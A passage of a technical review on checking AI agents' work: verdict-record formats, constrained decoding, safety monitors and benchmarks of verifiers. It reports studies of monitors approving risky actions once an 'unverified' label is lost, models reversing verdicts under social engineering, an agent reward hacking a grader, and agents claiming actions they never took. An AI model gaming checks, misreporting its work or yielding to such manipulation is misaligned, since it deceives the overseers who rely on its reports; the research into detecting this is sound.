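Liu describes using stronger models to check new research. OSVerify found a mistake in each of eleven mathematical preprints from OpenAI, which experts confirmed, although the main conclusions survived revision. It also found an error in a draft co-written by Liu that had passed twelve rounds of review by other AI systems. These examples show that the method can find errors that others miss, but successes alone can't establish its false-alarm rate.

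In VERAS, the challenger has to support an objection by naming the rule, the affected records, the values it observed and the limit they exceed. Such an objection is much easier to check than "this schedule looks unsafe". VERAS uses the challenger's report to guide the next revision and leaves acceptance to code checks, so an invented objection may waste time but can't by itself cause the result to be rejected.

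Jin and colleagues turn the whole review into one narrow observation. Suppose a model says that a shadow is in the left lung, and a second attempt puts it in the right. Their method, MirageCheck, works as follows:

1. It turns the disagreement into a neutral question, here which side the shadow is on.
2. A fresh call to the same model receives the image and this question, but neither answer, and records what it sees.
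3. Another call decides which answer the recorded observation supports. The original approval stands only if the observation supports the original answer.

This reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 points compared with the best method that judged without seeing the proposed answer. An earlier version of the idea withdrew approval from 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also from 12.1% of the right ones. This was a net benefit on these datasets because more than half of the accepted answers were wrong. At the same rates, the check would withdraw approval from more right answers than wrong ones if more than about two thirds of the accepted answers were right.

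## Experiments with structured decision outputs

A structured decision output, or verdict record, gives reviewers fixed fields for naming the broken rule and the affected records. An objection with these details is easy to check, but few reviewers include them unless the designer requires it.

| Field | What it contains | What code can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact statement under review | Tie the verdict to that statement and no other |
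| Decision | Approve, reject or unverified | Choose the next action |
| Evidence | A place in a source, and the words or value found there | Look up the place and compare |
| Reason for abstaining | For example, "source did not open" or "source is ambiguous" | Retry in one case, ask a person in the other |
| Status | Whether the work may continue | Open or close the gate |

The model fills in every field except the status. Code should set that one, because otherwise a reviewer could release its own mistakes.

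*Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* (Rossiello and Subramanian, 2026) describes an IBM system in which agents write programs to analyse live data. A checking agent issues a report with a status, three yes-or-no fields and a list of issues. Errors block the program, warnings let it continue with a caveat, and a rejection can send it back for rewriting. In the paper's sample report, the status is "VALIDATED" although the field for the run-time check is "false". That check runs only when sample data is available, so "false" could mean that the program failed or that the check never ran. A third value, "not run", would distinguish these cases. The paper presents use cases but no benchmark, so it gives no catch rate.

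### How a program forces the format

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. In constrained decoding, a program assigns zero probability to every token that would violate the required format, and the model picks from the rest. At the start of the decision field, for example, the model can only write a token that begins one of the permitted words. The output always parses, unless a length limit cuts it off.

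If $V$ is the set of permitted options and each option is a single token, the new probability of an option $x$ is

$$P'(x) = \frac{P(x)}{\sum_{y \in V} P(y)}$$

Suppose a model would write "unclear" with probability 70%, "approve" with 20% and "reject" with 10%, but the list of allowed answers contains only "approve" and "reject". The model now writes "approve" two times out of three, and the record doesn't show that its most likely answer was "unclear". Adding "unverified" to the list lets the model abstain, though it may not do so.

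*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model write freely and validates the result afterwards. Its code requires every field and accepts only listed values. It allows one retry after a format error. If the retry also fails, the code records a failure, which never counts as evidence in favour of the work.

Format checks also raise false alarms. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on data-preparation tasks. In 22 of 147 runs, the controlling program rejected an answer they call otherwise acceptable because the model had submitted it inside an extra layer of wrapping. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this mistake in only 2 of 148 runs. A more tolerant parser would have passed these answers on to a check of their content.

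### One record, three outcomes

In the invented annual report, revenue is 46.0 for 2025 and is forecast to be 52.0 for 2026. A reviewer has to judge the figure that step 1 extracted. The code first checks that every field is present and that the decision is on the list. Then it opens the cell named in the evidence field and compares its value and year with the claim.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Missing field |
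|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 2025 revenue was 46.0 | 2025 revenue was 52.0 | 2025 revenue was 52.0 |
| Reviewer's decision | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Evidence | Row "Revenue", column "2025", value 46.0 | Row "Revenue", column "2026", value 52.0 | None |
| Look-up | Value and year match | Value matches, year does not | Impossible |
| Status set by code | Continue | Return to step 1 | Ask the reviewer again |

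In the middle column, the reviewer has made the same mistake as the extracting model. The record shows that the quoted number is in the table, but in the column for the wrong year. The code overrides the approval and sends the reason back to step 1. It would stop retrying after, for example, two failed attempts and pass the case to a person.

In the last column, the code ignores the word "approve" because the record is missing a field. If the second record is also incomplete, the code marks the claim "unverified", leaves the page unpublished and sends the case to a person. A program that accepted incomplete records would let a malfunctioning reviewer cause errors without anyone noticing.

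Constrained decoding would prevent the missing field, but the model could still fill it with "see annual report" without citing a specific paragraph. The look-up also works only when the claim is a figure. If the page attributes growth to demand in Asia, code can confirm that the cited paragraph exists, but somebody still has to judge whether it supports the explanation.

### Complete forms and bad judgements

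*Evaluation Theater*, a paper from ICML 2026, shows that a format check can completely miss a bad judgement. The researchers simulated a security-operations pipeline with eight leading models and studied 193 cases in which a model changed its verdict. The change was legitimate in 144 cases. In the other 49, someone had manipulated the model through social engineering.

A gate checked whether each record addressed all the evidence. All 193 records received a perfect score, and the gate blocked none of them. Its likelihood ratio on these cases was therefore exactly 1, so an approval did not indicate which kind of change had occurred. In some cases, the model's structured output included a suspicion, but the model still changed the verdict.

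The researchers propose a different measure, the Cognitive Compliance Index, which scores the content of a response instead of its completeness. Their abstract mentions "content signals" that the gate ignores, but it doesn't name them or give a formula. One obvious candidate is a written suspicion followed by a changed verdict.

The index separated legitimate changes from capitulations with an AUROC of 0.934 (95% confidence interval 0.899 to 0.966). This is the probability that the index correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of one legitimate change and one capitulation. It correctly ranked about 6,590 of the 7,056 possible pairs (144 × 49).

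AUROC measures how well the index separates manipulated from legitimate changes across all cut-offs, not the share of manipulated changes it would catch at a particular one. To use the index as a gate, a team would have to choose a cut-off and measure how many legitimate changes it blocks. The result also comes from one simulated setting, and manipulation in another field might leave different traces in the text.

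Ordinary tool calls have the same weakness without any manipulation. *Agent Seer* (2026) cites FuncBenchGen, a test in which Maekawa and colleagues found that models made syntactically valid calls but passed outdated or wrong arguments from one call to the next.

### Quotations, and whether anyone used them

If the evidence field must contain a verbatim quotation, code can search for it in the source. The search should ignore differences in spacing and line breaks and, as with a code edit, require a unique match so that the quotation identifies a single passage. This check takes very little compute and exposes any quotation that the model made up or paraphrased. A failed match doesn't prove the claim false, because the model may have corrected a typo or joined two sentences, so it is better to mark the claim "unverified" than to reject it.

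A successful match doesn't prove much either. A check on the value alone would accept the forecast of 52.0, because it is quoted accurately, so the record above also includes the column. Even a relevant quotation may have played no part in the decision.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) found that agents often don't use the evidence they collect. The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each step in the traces as one of six operations, such as forming a hypothesis, testing it or updating a belief, and linked steps that depended on each other. In 68% of traces, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. An agent that works this way could still fill in an evidence field accurately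 after reaching its conclusion on other grounds.

These percentages depend on the judgement of Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the three models that ran the tasks. Choosing one of six labels is itself a structured decision, so a label can be valid but wrong.

### "Unverified" labels that disappear

A reviewer may abstain correctly and still have no effect, because a later step drops the warning. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, studied this with models acting as safety monitors, which approve or refuse an action that another agent proposes. Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be acceptable only with authorization, such as giving a contractor access to an internal system, and 16 safe ones. Each came with one of four notes:

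- **No claim:** the request alone.
- **Marked unverified:** "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized".
- **Label removed:** "this action is authorized".
- **Marked verified:** "VERIFIED: this action is authorized".

The table shows five of the eleven monitors' approval of the risky actions. For the open models, including Qwen and Llama, the figures are average probabilities of the word "approve", not counts of decisions.

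| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Label removed | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

Without the label, the first four monitors treated a bare assertion almost exactly like a verified one. Qwen2.5-3B did worse, refusing nearly everything when there was no claim but approving nearly everything once the note mentioned authorization, even with "UNVERIFIED" in front. Five of the eleven monitors responded clearly to the label. Most of the monitors are small or from 2024, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest, showed the largest effect.

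Removing the label also removed the words "Planner-Agent asserts that". A further test suggests that the label mattered more than those words, at least for Qwen2.5-14B. The model still approved 87% of the risky actions when "requester-reported" replaced "UNVERIFIED".

Hu next measured how often ordinary processing destroys the warning label. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 independently judged whether the warning's meaning had survived, and they agreed closely. Across 60 outputs from five summarizing models, 10% to 13% had lost the warning outright, with most of the losses coming from the smallest model. Models that compressed notes for storage in an agent's memory did far worse, losing the warning in 36% to 90% of their notes, depending on the model. When GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries instead, it overstated the losses about sixfold, reporting them in 75% of the summaries, so such an audit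 needs a capable judge.

In a complete pipeline, one small model summarized each note, another compressed the summary, and a monitor decided whether to approve the action. Monitors approved 0% to 5% of risky actions with the original label and 57% to 81% after the processing, depending on the monitor. However, the label did not make the monitors good at telling risky requests from safe ones, since they also refused 47% to 100% of the safe requests when it was present. After the processing, they refused no safe requests.

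The lost label explains only part of this rise. It disappeared from the notes on 15 of the 40 risky actions, and the monitors approved 68% to 85% of those. The published averages imply approval rates of about 50% to 79% on the other 25, even though some of the warning had survived. Hu also tried a better summarizer that kept the wording 98% of the time, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48%. Its summaries often stated the authorization first and moved the caveat to the end, as in "authorized and within policy. Verification not available."

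Telling the monitor to refuse anything unverified worked for two of the Qwen models. But it made the smallest tested Qwen model more vulnerable and led Llama to refuse many requests with verified authorization.

Hu recommends attaching the verification status to the claim as structured data that the monitor reads directly, but has not built such a system. A JSON field alone isn't enough if a model rewrites it. When Llama-3.1-8B summarized the handoff, the status survived in 10% of cases as a JSON field and in all cases as prose. With Qwen2.5-7B, it survived in 85% to 88% of cases as JSON and 20% to 25% as prose. It is safer for code to pass the field directly to the monitor, bypassing the summarizer, so that no model can drop it.

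The stored status should also include what set it. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that a model's verdict on a piece of work is the same kind of claim as the work itself. If "verified" can mean either that code compared two values or that another model agreed, the next step can't determine how much to rely on it.

### Asking for caveats

A status field can preserve a doubt only if someone records it. Chen and Arifuzzaman investigated whether models fail to mention problems in data because they can't see them or because they haven't been instructed to report them. Their tasks start from raw files with known hazards, such as missing coverage, unconverted units, or a list of companies in a share index that omits companies that later left the index, which makes past returns look too good.

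They compared Claude Haiku 4.5 working freely with the same model in a loop of four stages:

1. **Plan.** The model notes the goals, the likely input files and the topics its answer should cover.
2. **Run.** It does the work with that plan in view, and may depart from it if the data disagree.
3. **Verify.** A model reviews the answer, while code checks the format of the files and can force a rejection.
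4. **Resolve.** The system retries with corrections or passes the case to a person.

Chen and Arifuzzaman compared 38 combinations of task and instructions, with three runs each. With the loop, the share of relevant hazards that the model mentioned rose from 73.8% to 89.8%. The loop did clearly better in 16 combinations and worse in 3, which is very unlikely to be chance. When the instructions did not name the hazard, the rate rose from 57.1% to 73.9%, so some of the original omissions came from the way the work was organised.

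The overall task score, which combines correct data with caveats, rose from 0.71 to 0.90, but checking contributed little to that gain. Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute 0.103 of it to planning and 0.087 to a more tolerant parser that accepted answers in an extra wrapper. The Verify and Resolve stages added 0.011, and cases that got worse lowered the score by about 0.02. The parser may also have contributed to the rise in caveats, but the size of that effect can't be measured from the stored outputs.

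A program counted the caveats by looking for keywords, and there is no figure for unnecessary caveats. The loop also did not help two weaker models. GPT-4o-mini filled its context with tool output before finishing, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made little use of the plan.

### From step scores to a decision to stop

Some verifiers return a number after each step, such as an estimated 35% chance that the run will succeed, instead of a word. The code then needs a rule for when to stop the run. The obvious rule is to stop whenever the score falls below a threshold, but this gives a long run many chances to trigger a false alarm.

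Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, control the false-alarm rate over the whole run. Their method needs past runs with known outcomes. After each step $t$, it compares how typical the scores so far are of failing and of successful runs:

$$M_t = \frac{P(\text{scores so far}\mid\text{failure})}{P(\text{scores so far}\mid\text{success})}$$

A simple statistical model, trained on some of the past runs, estimates the chance $g$ of success given the scores. With $\pi$ as the overall share of successes, Bayes' rule gives

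$$M_t = \frac{1-g}{g}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If 60% of runs succeed but the chance of success estimated from one run's scores is now 30%, $M_t$ is (0.7/0.3) × (0.6/0.4), or 3.5. Scores like these are 3.5 times as common in failing runs as in successful ones.

The method sets the threshold using successful runs held out from training. It records the highest value of $M$ in each run and chooses a threshold that few of these values exceed, with a margin for the small sample. Using the highest value accounts for every step at which a successful run could have set off the alarm.

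To limit false alarms to 10%, the method needs at least 49 successful runs to set its threshold, if the allowed error is divided between its two sources as in Sadhuka and colleagues' experiments. A 5% limit requires at least 116. With fewer runs, the method never raises an alarm. The guarantee also requires new runs to resemble the old ones, so a team that changes its model or prompts should collect new data.

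The table shows results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, with the false-alarm limit at 40%.

| Rule | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 84% | 60% |
| Raw score with a calibrated limit | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

E-valuator met its guarantee and caught most failures, but false alarms on 31% of successful runs are a lot for ordinary use. If four in five runs succeed, about 404 of every 1,000 runs would trigger an alarm, and 248 of those alarms would be false.

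Early stopping also doesn't always save many tokens. On a set of mathematics problems, E-valuator used 84% of the usual tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have done almost as well. The other methods needed over 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy, so they were worse than skipping at random.

### Evidence that others can replay

A score gives a person nothing to examine when the pipeline stops. Sun and colleagues' Agent-as-a-Verifier instead returns a certificate with the claims, the checks, the saved evidence and a verdict. It divides the work among six model roles, and ordinary code coordinates them:

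1. One role breaks the agent's account into claims. Another writes down what the task requires, without seeing that account, so that the agent can't narrow its own goal.
2. A critic looks for gaps in the requirements, and for any that would reject a correct solution.
3. Three more roles propose a way to check each requirement, run the check and review the evidence.
4. Code combines the results into a verdict. No model can award a pass.

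The possible verdicts, from best to worst, are verified, supported, partial, unverified and refuted. "Partial" means that every check that ran succeeded but some could not run, while a crashed check leads to "unverified" unless another check refutes the work. The system also distinguishes what a tool log records from what the finished files contain, and the final result can't pass on the basis of a log alone. This rule would have helped with the airline tool that reported a change it never made.

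Sun and colleagues tested the system on 445 recorded traces from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Each of the 89 tasks had five traces, and the verifier had to pick a successful one. The choice mattered on only 36 tasks, because all five traces had succeeded on 50 and all five had failed on three.

| Method | All 89 tasks | The 36 tasks where the choice mattered |
|---|---|---|
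| Scores from the same model | 74 | 24 |
| Best published scoring method | about 78 | about 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | 80 | 30 |

The scoring rule favours Agent-as-a-Verifier because it counts a task as a success if any of the traces tied for first place passed, and five possible verdicts produce ties much more easily than fine-grained scores do. A verifier that gave every trace the same verdict would score 86. Ties may therefore account for some or all of the six-task lead over the same model, depending on how many there were.

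The certificates make the mistakes easier to diagnose. Of the six misses among the 36 tasks, two came from checks that relied on something the agent had left behind. In two others, the verifier read a requirement too literally and refuted the only correct trace. In the last two, the decisive checks could not run, for instance because they needed an image model that was unavailable.

One certificate also exposed a fault that the benchmark had missed. The task was to write a fast program that finds a small matrix's largest eigenvalue, which describes how strongly the matrix stretches certain vectors, and a matching vector. After trying 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one for which the program's answer failed the test printed in the task. The certificate contains that matrix, so anyone can reproduce the failure. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfied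 the grader instead of the task. The failure could also be taken for an ordinary rounding bug, since some entries in the matrix are around $10^{23}$, but the agent had seen a similar failure in its own stress test and kept the code.

In a separate experiment, an agent received the verifier's objections while it was still working. It solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 63 for the plain agent, 45 of 50 computer-security tasks, compared with 37, and 11 of 12 hard mathematics problems, compared with 8. Across all three sets, 30 tasks went from failure to success and 9 from success to failure, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But runs took about ten times as long, and Sun and colleagues did not give the plain agent the same extra time to check its work or try again.

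## Tests of the checkers themselves

When a verifier misses an error, the miss leaves no record, so a team can measure the verifier's catch rate only by testing it on work whose correct verdict is already known, as with Leni's spreadsheets.

### How to build such a test

1. Collect recorded runs, some sound and some faulty, and establish the right verdict on each. People can judge the runs, or an experimenter can plant the faults.
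2. Give the verifier the runs without the verdicts, along with the evidence it would have in use.
3. Count the faulty runs it passes and the sound runs it flags, and report the two rates separately.
4. Decide in advance how to count abstentions.

How a test counts abstentions can greatly change a verifier's catch rate. Suppose a verifier judges 60 of 100 faulty runs, gets all 60 right and abstains on the rest. Its catch rate is 100% if the test drops the abstentions and 60% if it counts them as misses. Counting them as misses stops a verifier from raising its score by skipping hard cases. But a gate that holds back unverified work would also stop the other 40 runs, so a team with such a gate should report abstentions separately from catches and misses.

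Faulty runs may also differ from sound ones in length or topic, so a verifier could score well by detecting those differences instead of the faults. A test can rule this out by pairing each faulty run with a sound one that is otherwise almost identical.

### Pairs that differ by one fault

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built 637 such pairs from recordings of Claude Opus 4.8 working as a personal assistant with simulated data. They made 49 pairs for each of 13 kinds of fault, including these six:

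| Fault | Faulty version | Sound version |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted call | A successful tool call is missing from the trace | The call is there |
| Flipped result | An error replaces a successful result | The result shows success |
| Invented action | The reply claims an action the agent never took | The reply claims an action the trace confirms |
| Missing value | The stored data lack a value that a tool reported | The value is there |
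| Changed value | The stored data contradict the reported value | The two agree |
| Moved call | The call comes after the final reply | The call comes before it |

For each version, the verifier judges one requirement, such as "the call succeeded", as met or unmet. The researchers excluded ambiguous recordings. For example, they did not delete a call if the agent had made an identical successful one elsewhere.

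Other faults simulate misconduct, such as obeying hostile instructions in a tool's output or cutting corners because the task looks like a test. One kind of fault tests whether the checker blames the agent unfairly. An outside service fails, but the agent was only required to try, so "met" is correct in both versions.

### Checking each claim before the verdict

Sanayei and colleagues wrote the test to evaluate their own verifier, Sauron, which works in four stages:

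1. A small model groups requirements that probably need the same evidence and writes a short summary of the run. The summary can guide the search but doesn't count as evidence.
2. An investigating model searches the trace and the stored data in small portions. It proposes claims and gives the exact location of the evidence for each.
3. Code fetches the material from that location. It compares exact values itself and sends claims that need interpretation to a separate model call, which receives only the claim and the cited material.
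4. The investigator proposes a verdict, which the system accepts only if confirmed claims support it. Requirements still open when the budget runs out become "unmet", with a marker for missing evidence.

In one example, a saved report gave a total of $1,147 for Amazon purchases, while the account data in the trace gave $1,832.48. The verifier needs both sources to find this error.

All the verifiers in the comparison used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. AutoRubric grades text with one model call per requirement, Gandalf is an agent that inspects files, and Archipelago compares the data before and after the run. Agent-as-a-Judge follows a fixed series of steps and is unrelated to Agent-as-a-Verifier.

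| Verifier | Receives the trace | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Yes | 97% | 2% |
| AutoRubric | Yes | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf | Yes | 74% | 7% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Yes | 78% | 42% |
| Gandalf | No | 52% | 43% |
| Archipelago | No | 58% | 50% |
| AutoRubric | No | 51% | 68% |

The overall score is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, averaged over the 13 kinds of fault. A verifier that always answers "met" would score about 8 points out of 100, because it is right about both versions in the unfair-blame test. Archipelago scored 8 and Gandalf without the trace scored 9, about the same as approving everything. This is unsurprising, since many of the faults are visible only in the trace.

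### Which faults remain hard

Sauron scored between 90 and 100 on every kind of fault except moved calls, where it scored 69. Moved calls account for about half of its total shortfall. AutoRubric with the trace scored 100 on them, perhaps because it receives the whole trace in order while Sauron reads it in portions. Sauron has code that compares the positions of two events, so its errors may come from how it chooses which events to compare.

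When the stored data contradicted the trace, the ranking changed:

| Verifier | Changed value | Missing value |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 90 | 100 |
| Archipelago | 55 | 100 |
| Gandalf with trace | −27 | −10 |
| AutoRubric with trace | −94 | −20 |

AutoRubric probably scored −94 because it abstained, which is the right response to a question about data it can't access. The edit changes only the stored data, which AutoRubric can't inspect, so it received the same material for both versions. If it had given the same verdict each time, it would have scored zero. But the test counts abstentions as errors on both versions, so a verifier that always abstains scores −100. Sanayei and colleagues say a negative score means a verifier flags sound runs more often than faulty ones, but that can hardly explain this result. This kind of fault alone contributes at least 7 of the 13 points in AutoRubric's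 false-alarm rate.

The comparison with Gandalf also depends on the set-up. Gandalf's developers let it open the trace as a file, whereas Sanayei and colleagues either withheld the trace or put all of it into the prompt. They did let Gandalf search the trace as a file in a separate test on TRAIL, a collection of 148 traces in which annotators had marked real errors. In general question-answering tasks, Sauron found 73% of the marked locations and Gandalf found 53%. In programming tasks, Sauron found 43% and Gandalf 24%. Sauron identified both the location and the kind of error in 44% of cases in question answering and 10% in programming. These figures are catch rates and don't count locations that a verifier wrongly flags.

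Another test compared the checkers' verdicts with human annotators' on 2,586 requirements from 100 unaltered runs. Sauron missed 21 unmet requirements and rejected 44 that were met. Gandalf, without the trace, missed 43 and wrongly rejected 78. Even 44 false alarms in 100 runs could be a lot for a gate that passes a run only if it meets all of its roughly 26 requirements.

Sanayei and colleagues also removed parts of Sauron one at a time. Its F1 fell by 15 points without access to the trace, but by only 3 points without the check on each of the investigator's claims. Removing that check also cut the cost by 40%.

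### Did the agent succeed on the website?

Agents that operate websites by clicking and typing are harder to check, because much of the evidence is in screenshots. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe how they built the Universal Verifier at Microsoft Research. One researcher ran 32 experiments over three weeks, comparing each version's verdicts with human ones. Agreement (Cohen's kappa) rose from nearly 0 to about 0.7.

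The researchers estimate that better lists of requirements produced roughly half of the gain. Early lists included things the user never asked for. For a task about finding concert performers' songs on Spotify, the list required ticket prices and web links, so a successful run was marked as a failure. The model also wrote requirements to match what the agent had done, until the researchers had it write the list before seeing the run. They also made each requirement independent, so that an agent would not lose points several times for one early mistake.

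Other changes concerned how the verifier uses evidence. It rates every screenshot for relevance to each requirement and examines the most relevant few for each, which avoids overloading the model or checking only the end of the run. It scores the run first from the agent's text alone and then with the screenshots, and differences between the two scores can expose invented claims. In one run, the agent reported an improvement of 6.2% when the page it had read showed 2.8%. A separate stage checks for side effects the user didn't request, such as an item left in a shopping cart.

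Rosset and colleagues use "false positive" for a failed run that the verifier accepts, which is a missed error in this report's terms. The table gives their figures for their own verifier and two older ones, converted to those terms.

| Verifier and model | Failures caught, 140 runs | Successes rejected, 140 runs | Failures caught, 106 runs | Successes rejected, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 55% | 24% | 40% | 12% |
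| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 90% | 44% | 72% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 78% | 33% | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 93% | 57% | 74% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 99% | 32% | 92% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier misses very few failures, but it rejects almost a third of successful runs. That may suit a team choosing training examples for a model, because a false success does more harm there than a discarded good run. If the verifier decided which results reached customers, it would block many good ones.

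The researchers also used the 140 runs to develop the verifier, so the other 106 are the better test. On those 106, the verifier agreed with people at a kappa of 0.58, about the same as the agreement between two annotators. But the annotators gave those verdicts after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. Against their earlier, independent verdicts, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, while the annotators agreed with one another at 0.57. The verifier rejected 62% of the runs the annotators had first judged successful.

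The annotators changed 34 verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One annotator had accepted a run meant to find the cheapest car meeting certain conditions, then noticed a cheaper one in the results. In other cases, the annotators may have deferred to the verifier's detailed explanation. A third person who saw the disputed evidence but not the verifier's verdict could have distinguished corrections from deference.

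### Why people agree less about the process

The Universal Verifier also gives a verdict on process, meaning how well the agent worked given the obstacles it met. If a login page blocks an agent that has done everything right, the process is good but the outcome is a failure. Agreement with people was lower for process than for outcome, at 0.59 on the 140 runs and 0.43 on the 106.

The annotators agreed less among themselves about process too, with a kappa of 0.36 to 0.45, compared with 0.57 for outcome. Whether a table was booked is mostly a question of fact, while whether the agent tried hard enough before giving up depends on what the judge considers reasonable. Converting scores to yes-or-no verdicts adds to the disagreement. Annotators scored the process from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.8 counted as good. Their scores differed by 0.21 on average, so two people could broadly agree,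 at 0.75 and 0.85, and still have opposite verdicts.

Small improvements in these figures may also be noise. When Rosset and colleagues had a coding agent continue their work on the verifier, identical prompts gave outcome kappas from 0.64 to 0.71.

### What the finished files add

Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, tested verifiers on spreadsheets, presentations and reports that agents had produced for 24 investment-banking tasks. Two bankers independently judged 2,464 requirements and agreed on 92.1%, and a senior reviewer settled the disagreements. The researchers' own verifier, Gandalf, works on a copy of the agent's files and can run code on them. In this test, AutoRubric received the full trace but no files, and Archipelago received text extracted from the files. The table shows the percentage of verdicts each verifier got wrong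 when using Gemini 3 Flash.

| What the verifier has to do | Gandalf | Archipelago | AutoRubric | Agent-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a single value with its source | 4.8% | 5.3% | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| Recalculate a figure | 7.0% | 9.0% | 11.8% | 19.3% |
| Check accounting rules | 10.9% | 13.0% | 16.2% | 23.9% |
| Trace a value across sheets or files | 15.4% | 14.5% | 14.1% | 28.8% |
| Judge visual presentation | 16.1% | 16.2% | 17.0% | 25.0% |
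| All nine kinds of check | 9.2% | 10.3% | 11.1% | 18.5% |

Access to the files seems to help most where the verifier has to recalculate something or apply accounting rules. Overall, it makes less difference than one might expect, probably because the trace records much of what the agent wrote into the files and many requirements state the expected value. The verifiers differed more in cost, at about $10 for Gandalf and $81 for AutoRubric, which resends the whole trace for every requirement. They also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of file access.

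Every verifier had trouble checking visual presentation and tracing a value from one place to another. The second weakness matters more for a pipeline, because catching a wrong figure at a handoff requires that tracing. Even with both files open, the verifier still has to work out which two cells should match.

On a second set of 24 personal-assistant tasks, Gandalf was wrong on 5.3% of requirements, AutoRubric on 7.6% and Archipelago on 21.8%. But on Sanayei and colleagues' own personal-assistant runs, Archipelago did about as well as Gandalf, and AutoRubric did badly. AutoRubric probably did worse partly because it received only the agent's final reply in those runs. A published error rate therefore applies to the evidence and settings the verifier was tested with, and a team that changes either needs to measure again. In both studies, the best verifier was the one the researchers had built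 themselves.

Changing a checker's model can change the kind of mistakes it makes without much effect on its overall score. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf missed about 115 unmet banking requirements and wrongly rejected about 111 met ones. With GPT-6.1-Sol, it missed about 22 and wrongly rejected about 266. Its F1 was 0.864 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.849 with GPT-6.1-Sol, a difference that could be due to chance.

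### Detectors that look only at the shape of a run

The verifiers above read what the agent did. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues at IBM, 2025) tests a method that is cheaper to run and uses 16 measurements of a trace, such as the time taken and the number of steps, tool calls and tokens. The traces came from a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant. The paper reports 4,275 traces for the first and 894 for the second, but its counts for the first add up to 4,725, so two digits were probably swapped.

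The best detector, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees and learns from labelled examples of normal and anomalous traces. Another, SVDD, learns only from normal traces and flags any trace that differs too much from them. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Detector and system | Accuracy | Anomalies caught | Normal traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, stock market | 98.0% | 425 of 438 | 1 of 271 |
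| SVDD, stock market | 96.5% | 422 of 438 | 9 of 271 |
| XGBoost, research writing | 94.8% | 85 of 86 | 6 of 49 |
| SVDD, research writing | 89.6% | 84 of 86 | 12 of 49 |

The labels make these results look better than they are. A trace counted as anomalous if it left the path an expert expected, contained an error status, or used any agent or tool more than once. A detector given the numbers of calls and different steps can largely relearn the last rule, which also labels a sensible second search as an anomaly. Failures with an error status aren't silent in the sense used here.

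The harder cases were traces where the agent took a short wrong path without repeating anything or triggering an error. On the stock-market data, SVDD missed all 13 anomalies that XGBoost missed, whereas leading judge models shared far fewer of their mistakes. Neither detector could find an error like the 52.0 in the revenue example, where the agent uses the right tool in the right order but reads the wrong column.

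### Why accuracy misleads when errors are rare

More than 60% of IBM's traces were anomalous, but the share could be far lower in a working pipeline. The comparison below assumes that 100 of 10,000 runs (1%) are faulty. The first detector is hypothetical, and the others have the catch rates and false-alarm rates measured above.

| Detector | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Accuracy | Alarms that are correct |
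|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | No alarms |
| XGBoost, stock-market rates | 97 | 37 | 99.6% | 72% |
| Sauron, rates on the paired test | 97 | 198 | 98.0% | 33% |
| XGBoost, research-writing rates | 99 | 1,212 | 87.9% | 8% |

When nearly all runs are sound, accuracy mostly measures how often a detector correctly passes sound runs. A detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, which is higher than Sauron's 98%, but it finds no errors.

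When faults are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones even at Sauron's false-alarm rate of 2%, as with Althoubi's command checker. The 72% in the second row is uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm among 271 normal traces. The actual false-alarm rate could be around 2%, and then two thirds of the alarms would be false, as in Sauron's row.

F1 gives no credit to a detector that flags nothing, but it too changes with the share of faulty runs. With Sauron's error rates, F1 is about 0.97 when half the runs are faulty and 0.49 when 1% are. A team should therefore take the two error rates from a published test and redo the calculation with its own estimate of how common faults are.

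### When the known verdict is wrong

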